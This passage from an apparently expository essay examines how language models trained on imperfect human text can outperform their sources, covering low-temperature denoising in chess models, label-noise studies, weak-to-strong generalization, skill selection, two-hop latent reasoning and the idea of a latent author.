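$$\text{softmax}(q; \tau)_y = \frac{e^{q_y/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} e^{q_{y'}/\tau}},$$

where $q_y$ is the probability of answer $y$. In practice, language models apply this function to the logarithms of the probabilities (up to a constant), which gives the power rule. Applied to the probabilities themselves, it changes them even at temperature 1, turning a 70/30 split into 60/40. In the first column of the table, the score at temperature 0.5 would be 29% instead of 64%. The theorems about low temperatures hold either way, because both versions converge on the most probable answer as $\tau$ approaches zero.

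### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where ratings put players of very different strength on one scale. Their data came from about a billion games played on the free website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained separate models, called ChessFormers, on games in which no player had a rating above 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models had 50 million parameters and learned only by next-token prediction on the written record of each game, without a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

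The researchers rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. They had first rated these levels at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 in several hundred games against the Maia bots, programs trained to play like people of a given rating. A ChessFormer that couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. The models' ratings come only from games between programs, so comparing them with people's ratings assumes that ratings carry over accurately from people to Maia, from Maia to Stockfish, and from Stockfish to the models.

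At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. They exceeded the limit of their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't exceed its limit at any temperature. An earlier model, Maia 1, learned from players rated between 1100 and 1200 but consistently plays at about 1500. Zhang and colleagues name it as the main inspiration for their work.

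Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious mistake, so the theory also suggests that a vote should help most in positions where such mistakes are likely. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had the first model play 100 games at temperature 0.001 against the weakest level of Stockfish. At each of the model's turns, they also sampled 100 moves from it at temperature 1 and used Stockfish's evaluation to estimate the chance of winning after each.

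Lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%. The model played Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. The gain in winning chances came mainly from a small share of positions, some of which improved by more than five percentage points. In one example, Black's queen can take a bishop or a rook, but either capture loses the queen on the next turn. Lowering the temperature shifts probability from these captures to a safe move that wins a pawn and gives check.

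Why did the third model fail? Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, while a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. The games of better players would then contain less disagreement for a vote to resolve. They measured this with the normalised entropy of the moves played in a position,

$$H = \frac{-\sum_{y} f(y \mid x)\log_2 f(y \mid x)}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|},$$

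where $f(y \mid x)$ is the share of players who chose move $y$ in position $x$ and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. The average was highest in the games of players rated up to 1000, lower with the limit at 1300 and lowest at 1500.

This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it. They could compute the entropy only for positions with more than 100 recorded moves, roughly 3,000 per data set. These are mostly openings and endgames, so the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game. All three models also ended up rated near 1500, which might be about as well as a network of this size can play without seeing the board. If the same network played well above 1500 after training on much stronger players, its size wouldn't explain the third model's failure. The first two results count as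 transcendence under either explanation.

The experiment also departs from the theorems, which assume that every source answers every question. In chess, most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the data, so there is just one recorded move and no others to average it with. Zhang and colleagues think that the model pools moves across similar positions. When they mapped its internal representations of games, they found that games clustered by which side was ahead. If that is the explanation, denoising depends on the model treating the right positions as similar, which the theorems don't account for. Most passages of text are also unique, so a language model would have to pool across similar passages.

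Another difference is that the models write each move character by character, so the vote is on characters rather than moves. If three knight moves have a combined probability of 45% and the best move, a queen move, has 40%, the model at temperature zero starts with the letter for a knight, whereas sharpening whole moves would pick the queen move.

Zhang and colleagues ran two smaller tests outside chess. In the first, a simulation, five sources sorted random points into ten classes, each using a distorted version of the correct rule. A simple linear model learned from 10,000 points, each labelled by one randomly chosen source, and beat the best source when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. In the second test, language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages (the SQuAD 2.0 data set), and their accuracy improved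 at lower temperatures. It is unknown whether these models beat their best source, because nobody measured how well the writers of the training data would have done.

### What a vote can't find

A vote can only choose among answers the sources already give. Zhang and colleagues stress this limit, writing that denoising "does not offer any evidence" that models can find new solutions beyond the reach of human experts. If no player in the data would consider a certain sacrifice, lowering the temperature won't make the model play it.

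However, a series of ordinary steps can add up to something that no source would have produced. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of avoiding a blunder on each move, independent of the other moves, and a game takes 40 moves. The player gets through the whole game without a blunder about 1.5% of the time. If the most common move is never a blunder, a model that always plays it would get through every game without one. Similarly, if people know how to do every step of a long calculation but usually slip somewhere, a model trained on their work might complete it more reliably than any of them.

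### A hundred sources that each know a fifth of the facts

The chess experiment couldn't control how the errors were distributed, because nobody can list the misconceptions of every Lichess player. Abreu and colleagues controlled the distribution by using artificial sources. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, the database behind parts of Wikipedia, and replaced the names with invented ones so that no model could have seen the facts before. They gave each source its own version of the network. With a fixed probability, a source had the correct version of a fact. Otherwise, it had a false version that replaced one of the fact's two entities with another of the same kind, such as one country with another.

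Each source wrote short paragraphs stating its beliefs in plain sentences. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on ten million of these paragraphs and asked it to complete the true facts. When there were 100 sources and each knew 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single source.

The number of sources matters because the errors have to spread out. With 100 sources, about 20 give the right version of a given fact, while the other 80 give false versions scattered over many entities, so few of them agree. With five sources, on average one would be right and four would be wrong, probably in four different ways, so the right version would be no more common than any of the false ones.

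The artificial sources made their errors independently. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people seldom do, because those who don't know a subject tend to share misconceptions about it. Their paper also covers sources that write mostly about what they know, which can help even when a simple vote would fail.

### Learning from wrong labels

Researchers in image recognition had reached similar conclusions years before. They typically train networks on labeled pictures, and some of the labels are wrong. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) show that a network can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A small network misread 1.01% of the test images when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half of the training images were given a wrong label at random, and only 8.23% when 80% were. They changed the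 labels once, before training, so the network couldn't average out the errors by seeing the same image with several labels.

This is skill denoising at temperature zero, since a classifier normally reports its most probable class. When 80% of the labels are wrong, the right digit appears 20% of the time and each of the nine wrong digits about 9% of the time. As in chess, the network can't take a majority vote on a single image, so it has to pool the labels of images that look alike.

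Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, went much further. For every correctly labelled digit, they added 100 with random labels, which left about 11% of the labels correct, compared with 10% by chance. The best network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. They also reached more than 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with ten random labels for each clean one. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, with five random labels per clean one, the right class was among the network's top five predictions more than 70% of the time.

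They attribute this to how networks learn. In each training step, a network adjusts itself to a batch of examples. Random labels push it in different directions and roughly cancel out, while correct labels keep pushing it the same way. More noise leaves a smaller signal, so larger batches help.

Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others by confusing each digit mainly with certain other digits. This made little difference until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later proved that when errors are spread evenly across the wrong labels, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, as long as the probability of a wrong label is below $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes. This limit is again the point at which the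 right label is no more common than any other, which is 90% wrong labels for ten classes.

A model needs more clean labels when the data is noisier. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. A language model may have enough text to overcome the noise on subjects that many people write about, but it may have only a handful of statements about rare facts. The experiments also assumed that errors depend at most on the class of an image and not on the image itself. Real mistakes often do depend on the image, since people misread a sloppy 7 more often than a neat one.

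### Stronger students and weaker teachers

Errors of that kind are central to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models in the role of the human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the larger model on correct answers as well. They measured success by the share of the gap between the two models that the student recovered,

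$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. A student that merely copied its teacher would score 0.

Students beat their teachers in nearly every case. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was much smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. The results were weaker on chess puzzles, where the smallest teachers gave almost no gain. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

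Averaging out errors explains only part of this. The students were base models from the GPT-4 family, which had already been trained on a lot of human text, so the labels may mainly have drawn out abilities they already had. Burns and colleagues call this a limitation of their analogy, because the students had already encountered human-level work on similar tasks. To reduce the problem, they repeated the experiment with image models that had been trained without labels. The teacher classified 56.6% of images correctly and its best student 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for the same student trained on correct labels. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the student having encountered the answers in earlier training, though this student too began with much better representations of images than its teacher.

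In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues held the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed which labels were wrong. Students became substantially more accurate than their labels when the errors were random. They improved little when the errors came from a teacher that used some of the students' own internal features, which made it easy to imitate. When the researchers added random errors to this teacher's labels, the students recovered to about the accuracy of the original labels, which means they had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

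More data makes the vote more reliable when errors are random, but it can also teach the student its teacher's consistent errors, because the teacher makes the same mistake each time it sees a similar example. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that fits the labels should imitate its teacher perfectly and do no better. They saw signs of this when the student was much larger than its teacher. Its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, though finding that moment requires the correct answers.

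So the students' advantage over a consistent teacher depends on imperfect imitation, whereas in the theorems of Zhang and colleagues the model imitates perfectly and the gain comes from the sampling. Larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Adding a training term that rewarded students for confidence in their own answers reduced the copying further. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

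Later theoretical work has mostly confirmed that the student must not imitate its teacher too closely. In the mathematical model in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), a student with plenty of data corrects its teacher's labels early in training, but further training can make it worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long, and adds that the teacher must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated. According to *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), the gain increases as teacher and student become less similar, which fits the experiment in which students copied errors based on their own features.

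A student can outperform its teacher without being a stronger model. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a teacher and student that are the same kind of linear model and learn by the same rule, without stopping early. The student still does better if the number of labels it receives is in the right range. With too few labels, it learns too little of the truth, and with too many, it inherits the teacher's errors. They cite a large 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar pattern, in which more labels from the teacher, beyond a certain point, shrank the student's advantage towards zero, even when the student was much larger.

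The gain can be large under favourable conditions. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple two-layer networks in which the student is wider than the teacher. For one class of problems, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so, ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of 0.0001. The paper also identifies conditions under which the gain is smaller or disappears.

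These theories describe much simpler systems than a language model, but they suggest that limited data won't keep a large model from learning popular mistakes. A widespread misconception appears in its training text thousands of times, often enough for the model to learn exactly when people repeat it. Lowering the temperature then helps only if more people write the truth than the misconception in the same contexts.

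## Can a model combine what specialists wrote into answers none of them had?

A popular misconception does little harm to a model if the people who hold it seldom write about the subject. Most people would answer a question about maritime law poorly, but they never write about maritime law, and lawyers do. A model that predicts what usually follows such a question will therefore mostly predict what lawyers write. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. Unlike skill denoising, it doesn't need errors to cancel out, because the model takes each answer from sources who know the subject.

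Their third mode, skill generalization, concerns questions that no source could answer alone. A lawyer and a cryptographer might each know half of what is needed to judge whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal. A model trained on the writings of both would have to combine their knowledge itself.

### Who writes about what

Suppose the lawyer and the cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test divided equally between the two fields, each scores 60%. Suppose also that each wrote 80% of the text about their own field, and the other wrote the rest. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator answers a legal question as the lawyer would 80% of the time and as the cryptographer would 20% of the time, so it is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The same holds for cryptography, so the model scores 78% on the whole test,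 higher than either specialist.

| Share of each field's text written by its specialist | Model's score at temperature 1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues' ceiling theorem applies only to the 50% row, where both people are equally likely to have answered. In the last row, each person writes mostly about the other's field, and the model does worse than either of them.

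Abreu and colleagues state a general condition for two sources, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_x(f_a)$ be the average score of source $a$ on question $x$, and let $g(a \mid x)$ be the probability that a text about $x$ comes from $a$. The model can beat both sources only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x)\big)\Big] > 0.$$

The first bracket is $a$'s advantage in skill on a question, and the second is $a$'s advantage in the amount of text. Their product is positive when the more skilled source also writes more. In the example with 80%, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for legal questions. For cryptography, both differences are negative, so the product is again 0.36. If the two people write the same amount about each field, the second bracket is always zero and the condition fails.

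The condition is necessary but not sufficient. To beat $a$, the model has to gain more from $b$'s contributions than it loses by them, and to beat $b$, it has to do the same with $a$'s. The proof adds these two inequalities to get the condition above, but the sum can be positive even when one of them fails. For example, if $a$ is right 90% of the time in both fields, $b$ is right 30% of the time, and $a$ writes 80% of everything, the product is again 0.36 throughout, but the model scores 78%, below $a$'s 90%.

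A lower temperature strengthens selection. Suppose each person always gives the same answer to the same question, so none of their mistakes are random. At temperature zero, the model gives the specialist's answer whenever the specialist wrote more than half of the text, and its score rises from 78% to 90%. It still repeats the mistakes the specialists make in their own fields.

### Five thousand small fields

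Abreu and colleagues tested selection on the invented facts they had used for denoising, roughly 54,500 statements about 25,000 entities. An algorithm divided the facts into 5,000 clusters of closely connected facts, averaging about 11 each, and these clusters served as fields of expertise. Each source knew either 1% or 10% of all the facts, depending on the experiment, and was more accurate in some clusters than in others.

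A setting called $\alpha$ controlled how closely the sources kept to what they knew. A source that was right about a cluster with probability $s$ wrote down a fact from it with probability

$$\alpha s + (1 - \alpha).$$

At $\alpha = 1$, a source never writes about a cluster it knows nothing about. At 0.8, the lowest value in the experiment, it includes a fact from such a cluster 20% of the time, compared with 100% for a cluster it knows completely. With enough sources, GPT-2 completed almost all the facts correctly, even when each source knew only 1% of them. Its accuracy rose consistently as $\alpha$ approached 1.

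A model needs many sources partly because at least one of them has to know each fact. If each source knows a random 1% of the facts, about 37% of the facts are known to nobody when there are 100 sources, and less than 1% when there are 500.

The experiment is a weaker test of shared misconceptions than it might seem. Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy when people who don't know a subject make the same mistakes, but they generated each source's false beliefs separately, so the mistakes were still scattered over many wrong answers. Suppose that 1% of the sources know a given fact, and the rest know nothing about its cluster. At $\alpha = 0.8$, only about 5% of the statements about that fact would be true. At temperature zero, the model could still give the true answer if the errors were scattered, but not if a single misconception made up the other 95%. For true statements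 to outnumber that misconception, $\alpha$ would have to be above 0.99, and if experts were rarer, the other sources would have to stay silent even more often.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) points to conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience as subjects where the people who talk the most may be the least accurate. In October 2023, Cunningham found that GPT-4 listed the characteristics of people born under Virgo as if they were facts. People who write about Virgos mostly believe in astrology, so the model answered like an astrologer, just as it answers questions about fish like a fish biologist.

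### Signs of a reliable source

When experts and amateurs write about the same topic, the topic alone doesn't reveal who is writing, but a web address might. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes training in which the model sees each document's address before its text. Earlier researchers put a code for the source or a quality score in front of each text, so that a user could later ask for text with a high score.

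*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several such labels. A model trained on text labeled with web addresses performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Quality scores and labels for topic or format had no noticeable effect on training speed, so knowing who published a text apparently helped more than a rating of its quality.

The address of a site full of false health claims also makes those claims easier to predict, so it can speed up training without making the model more accurate about health. Faster training therefore isn't evidence that models give more weight to reliable sources.

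Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) address trust more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. Their training texts contained tagged definitions, and a model could learn whether a given tag reliably went with definitions that agreed with what it already knew. They argue that this can affect how much the model learns from new statements with the same tag. If so, a model could judge a source by the claims it can check and apply that judgement to claims it can't. However, the experiment used artificial tags, which are a much more consistent signal than the reputation of a real website.

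Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied small artificial languages whose hidden structure the researchers controlled. Models trained with labels did better after long prompts than models trained without them, but were worse at inferring the hidden structure from short prompts. Always having a label reduces a model's need to infer the kind of document from the text. Most training text has no such label, so ordinary models have to infer the kind of author from the wording. This is also why a prompt can steer them towards an expert's answers.

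### Cunningham's model of the imitator

Cunningham's essay includes a small mathematical model of when an imitator beats the people it imitates. In it, a question is a list of features, each +1 or −1. The right answer is a weighted sum of the features, and nobody can observe the weights directly. People estimate the weights from questions whose answers they have seen, and write down some questions and answers. A computer estimates the weights from what they wrote.

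If one person writes down everything they have seen, the computer ends up with exactly the same beliefs. If they write down only part of it, the computer will generally do worse than that person on questions the writing doesn't cover. The computer has an advantage when the person's answers contain random errors, because it can average them out. When two people write down what they have seen, the computer can combine their writing into answers that neither of them had.

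Suppose the true weights in Cunningham's example are $w_1 = 5$, $w_2 = 2$ and $w_3 = 1$. Anna and Ben have both seen that $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 8$. Anna has also seen that $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 4$, and Ben has also seen that $w_1 + w_2 - w_3 = 6$. What is $w_1 - w_2 - w_3$?

Anna can work out that $w_2$ is 2, but she knows only that $w_1$ and $w_3$ add up to 6. If she has no reason to think either is larger, she guesses 3 for both and answers −2. Ben knows $w_3$ is 1, guesses 3.5 for each of the others, and answers −1. A computer given both sets of notes can calculate 4 + 6 − 8 = 2, the correct answer.

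The result depends on Anna and Ben writing down only what they have seen. Cunningham conjectures that if they also wrote down their guesses for every other question, the computer would learn the average of their beliefs, which here means weights of 3.25, 2.75 and 2. It would then answer −1.5 to the new question and 2.5 to the question that Anna has seen answered as 4, even though Anna and Ben would know exactly as much as before.

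Cunningham calls the successful case interpolation, and it corresponds closely to skill generalization. He adds two mechanisms outside the taxonomy. First, a model may have better prior expectations than people do about which patterns are likely. A model trained on astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. Its answer would then depend on the wording of the prompt. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it would answer as an astronomer would. If given the start of a record saying that on 16 June Venus "was observed to be", it would use the cycle to predict the observation itself. The second mechanism is tacit knowledge. People can recognise a persuasive text without being able to write one, so a program that has learned to predict their judgements could search for texts they would find more persuasive than their own.

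Cunningham also distinguishes four standards for calling a model superhuman. Its error can be smaller than people's average error, the error of their averaged answer, the error of the best single person, or the error of whoever does best on each question. The third standard is close to transcendence. Cunningham thinks that reducing noise and combining expertise can easily meet the first three, but that the fourth requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. In the example, the computer meets the fourth standard, since both people get the new question wrong. Anna and Ben could still have reached any of its answers together by comparing notes.

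He acknowledges that his evidence from real language models is thin. He couldn't name a clear question that a model answers reliably and no human can. The nearest cases were a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode and GPT-3's performance in Catalan. Only 0.02% of GPT-3's training text was in Catalan, so it could probably answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew the answer to. He thought models could in principle translate between two languages with no common speaker, but knew of no confirmed case.

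### Questions that span two specialists

Abreu and colleagues tested generalization with two-step questions about an invented world, such as who heads the government of the place where a character called Glimmerhold died. The answer, Morrathis Voidstrider, depends on two facts, that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss and that Voidstrider heads the government there. If one source has only the first fact and another has only the second, neither has enough information to answer the question.

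This harder task used Llama 3.2, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta. Each source knew one cluster of facts and wrote only true statements. The training data consisted of six million paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 two-step statements, each combining two facts that the same source knew. Those combined statements showed the model what a two-step statement looks like. The test had about 65,000 questions that each required combining two facts from different clusters.

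With all 80,000 examples, the model answered 34% of the test questions correctly. A model could get 20% by a shortcut, such as always naming the most common entity of the right type. More varied phrasing of the single facts raised the score to 37%, while varied phrasing of the two-step statements had no effect. When the model wrote out the intermediate entity before answering, the score was over 60%. Without that step, it failed on about two thirds of the questions, even though all the models were nearly perfect on the single facts needed to answer them.

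The written step helps because it replaces one unfamiliar question with two familiar ones. No specialist could have named the head of government of the place where Glimmerhold died. But one specialist wrote about where Glimmerhold died, so the model can predict "Galadron Abyss". Once those words are in the context, the model only has to predict who governs Galadron Abyss, which another specialist wrote about. Abreu and colleagues describe this as reducing skill generalization to skill selection, because each prediction now needs only one specialist's knowledge.

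By that reasoning, the score should have been far above 60%, because a model that gets each fact right 98% of the time should get both right about 96% of the time. Something else must have lowered the score, perhaps the change from the paragraphs in which the model learned the facts to the question format of the test.

Why should a model learn to combine facts at all, when it could simply memorise the two-step statements? Abreu and colleagues offer a theoretical argument based on simplicity. A learner that memorises needs one table entry for each two-step statement in its training data, of which there are $|D|$. A learner that combines facts needs one entry for each single fact, $|F^{(1)}|$, plus a fixed cost $\kappa$ for the machinery that looks up one fact and then another. If learners prefer the smaller table, they will combine facts when

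$$|D| > |F^{(1)}| + \kappa.$$

Two-step statements can easily outnumber single facts. For example, five facts about who died in a place and four facts about the place make nine facts, but they combine into 20 two-step statements. The experiment had 80,000 two-step statements and about 54,500 facts, so combining would be simpler as long as $\kappa$ was below about 25,500. In that case, by this argument, the model should switch to combining facts and answer all the questions. Instead, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the number of examples and reached only 34%, so real training evidently doesn't just find the smallest table.

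### Joining facts without writing the steps

Later experiments help explain why the unwritten step is so hard. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about who was married to whom and where the spouses were born. The training data also included two-step questions with answers for 450 couples, and the test used another 243 couples. The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they could not.

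One possible cause is the order of the layers. A transformer processes a token through its layers in a fixed sequence, so it has to find the spouse in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues trained facts about spouses into lower layers and facts about birthplaces into higher ones, but the models still failed. The models also failed when an extra training signal pushed them to represent the spouse internally.

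But the same models could combine two facts when both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also often succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was real. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. No text had linked Kevin to Python's creator, so the model had to combine facts from separate documents.

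Success at combining two real facts is harder to interpret. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it can answer without using her birth year or knowing where the Olympics were held. They therefore exclude questions where the first entity and the answer might have appeared together in training. According to Balesni and colleagues, memorised answers explain much, but not all, of models' success on two-fact questions when the models don't write out intermediate steps.

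In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a pattern that may connect these results. They trained a small eight-layer transformer on artificial facts. All the facts appeared alone, and some also appeared as parts of two-step questions. After long training, the model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already appeared in other two-step questions, even if the first fact had only appeared alone. It always failed if the second fact had only appeared alone.

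The cause was in the upper layers. By the fifth layer, the model had correctly identified the entity that links the two facts, and the remaining layers had to use it to look up the second fact. But when a fact appears alone in training, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers learn only to pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact themselves. When the researchers made the lower and upper halves of the network share their parameters and ran the text through them twice, the same parameters could handle both lookups, and the model generalised to all the kinds of question.

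This finding could explain why GPT-4o and the others could use the fact of who created Python but not an invented birthplace. The real fact has probably served as the second step in many sentences, whereas the invented one had only appeared alone. The finding also implies that if a specialist's result appears only in the original paper and nobody has used it to draw a further conclusion, a model of this kind could recite the result but couldn't use it as an unwritten second step.

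Joining facts can be hard even when they are all in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of base models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt lists three people's birth years and, for each person, names someone else born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of one of those other people. The largest transformers were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three years, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage. These models had far less training than Llama 3, which may explain why Balesni and colleagues had more success with facts in the prompt.

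Some newer methods directly train a model to work out the intermediate step without writing it in its answer. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), models learned to form "thinking states" and answered two-step questions about as accurately as models that wrote out their steps, but faster. Such training goes beyond predicting the next token. For models without it, the reliable way to combine two specialists' facts is still to write down the first before recalling the second.

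### Facts and rules that no document states

Answering a two-step question means combining two facts, each of which somebody stated. Models can also infer a fact that no document states from hints spread over thousands of documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between known cities and an unnamed place such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added small errors to the distances. One distance narrows the place down to a circle on the map, and several distances can single out a point.

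The training data included about 5,000 examples for each of five unnamed places. When asked after training which city a number stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. They had no examples in the prompt and wrote no intermediate steps, so they must have formed the link between "City 50337" and Paris during training. That link makes thousands of distances easier to predict, which may be why training produces it.

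Treutlein and colleagues found the same ability in four other tasks. Models trained only on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write its definition in code or compute its inverse, even for functions with unusual constants, such as $x + 883$. Other models learned how biased a coin was from documents that each recorded one flip. Distinguishing a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many documents. The probabilities given by 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4 identified the right coin.

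The ability was unreliable. Models struggled with somewhat more complicated functions, beating the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one learned function to the result of another, and by 20% when they had to add or subtract. The training data also consisted entirely of relevant hints. On the internet, the hints would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents, although Treutlein and colleagues note that the greater variety might also help. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, but the two may differ in more than size.

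*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) tested whether a model could learn the rules of a small world from sequences of actions alone. In one of the paper's five worlds, a gripper stacks blocks and can put block A on block B only if it is holding A and nothing is on top of B. The training sequences listed actions and showed which were possible at each point, but didn't state the rules or describe the situation between the first action and the last.

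Standard transformers judged the training sequences almost perfectly. On test sequences up to four times as long (twice as long for the maze), they judged only 24% to 58% correctly from start to finish. About 25% of the test sequences in four of the worlds, and 50% in the maze, were no longer than the training sequences. One of the two standard designs scored close to these shares, which suggests that it failed on almost all the longer sequences.

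Yet the same networks contained nearly perfect rules. The researchers had each network classify facts about the world as true or false after every action in the short sequences. A program then used these classifications to work out what each action requires and changes. With these rules, an ordinary planning program solved 98% to 100% of problems whose starting positions and goals hadn't appeared in training. When the researchers extracted the rules from the long sequences instead, the planner solved at most 32%, and usually almost none. The rules from short sequences outperformed the network itself partly because the extraction used the network's most frequent classifications, which removed occasional errors, much as a majority vote does.

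A transformer uses its attention mechanism to look back at earlier tokens. Núñez-Molina and colleagues fixed the problem with long sequences by replacing the usual mechanism with one that favours the most recent relevant token. This suits the task because whether anything is on top of block B depends on the last action that affected B, however long ago it was. The new network judged 96% to almost 100% of the long sequences correctly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for such failures. A transformer can look up any earlier token, so next-token prediction doesn't force it to keep a compact summary of the current situation. The paper reports better planning when a model also learns to predict its own next internal state.

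The planning experiment shows that a model can recover rules from examples that don't state them, but its training data was unusually informative. Half of the actions offered in training were impossible and labelled as such. Ordinary text mostly records what people did and seldom identifies impossible actions.

### Skills that no source has

Abreu and colleagues note that their taxonomy doesn't cover skill discovery. In denoising and selection, some source already gives the right answer. In generalization, the sources contain the pieces of the answer, and the training data usually shows how to combine such pieces. Discovery would mean learning a skill that can't be assembled this way. Examples would be a model learning to factor large numbers from Yudkowsky's lists of primes, or finding Cunningham's unnoticed cycle in the astronomical records.

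The boundary between combining known facts and generalization isn't sharp. A mathematical proof may consist entirely of familiar steps and still establish something nobody knew, so combining enough known pieces can amount to a discovery. The experiments with invented facts can't show whether models make such discoveries, because the researchers chose the hidden facts and rules and already knew the answers. A test of discovery needs questions that nobody could answer when the model was trained, and an independent way to check the answers afterwards.

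## Can a model simulate a better author than any in its data?

Most text comes without a description of its author, so a model has to infer from the wording whether a page about vaccines comes from an immunologist or from someone who has read a few forum posts. This unstated writer, with a particular skill and viewpoint, is the latent author.

Users can word their prompts to make an expert author more probable, and so get expert answers even where most of the data is poor. In 2023 Sutskever suggested going further and asking what someone wiser than any real person would do. Simulating such a person takes a different ability, and the evidence that models have it is much weaker.

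### Why a predictor has to guess who is writing

Suppose half of all writers spell "colour" and the other half "color", and nobody switches. A predictor that ignores who is writing always gives each spelling a probability of 50%, so its loss on a text that uses the word 20 times includes 20 bits for the spelling. A predictor that uses the first spelling to predict the rest has a loss of one bit on the first use and almost none afterwards. It can reduce its loss in the same way by using evidence of any other consistent difference between writers, including what they know.

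Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, treats training text as the work of many people with different beliefs and goals, each of whom writes to achieve something. On this view, the probability of the next token is a sum over possible authors $a$,

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid x_{<t})\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a).$$

The first factor is the probability that author $a$ is writing, given the context, and the second is the probability that this author would write token $x_t$ next. The formula describes an ideal forecast. A real network that predicts well has to behave roughly as if it had a list of authors, though it doesn't need an actual list.

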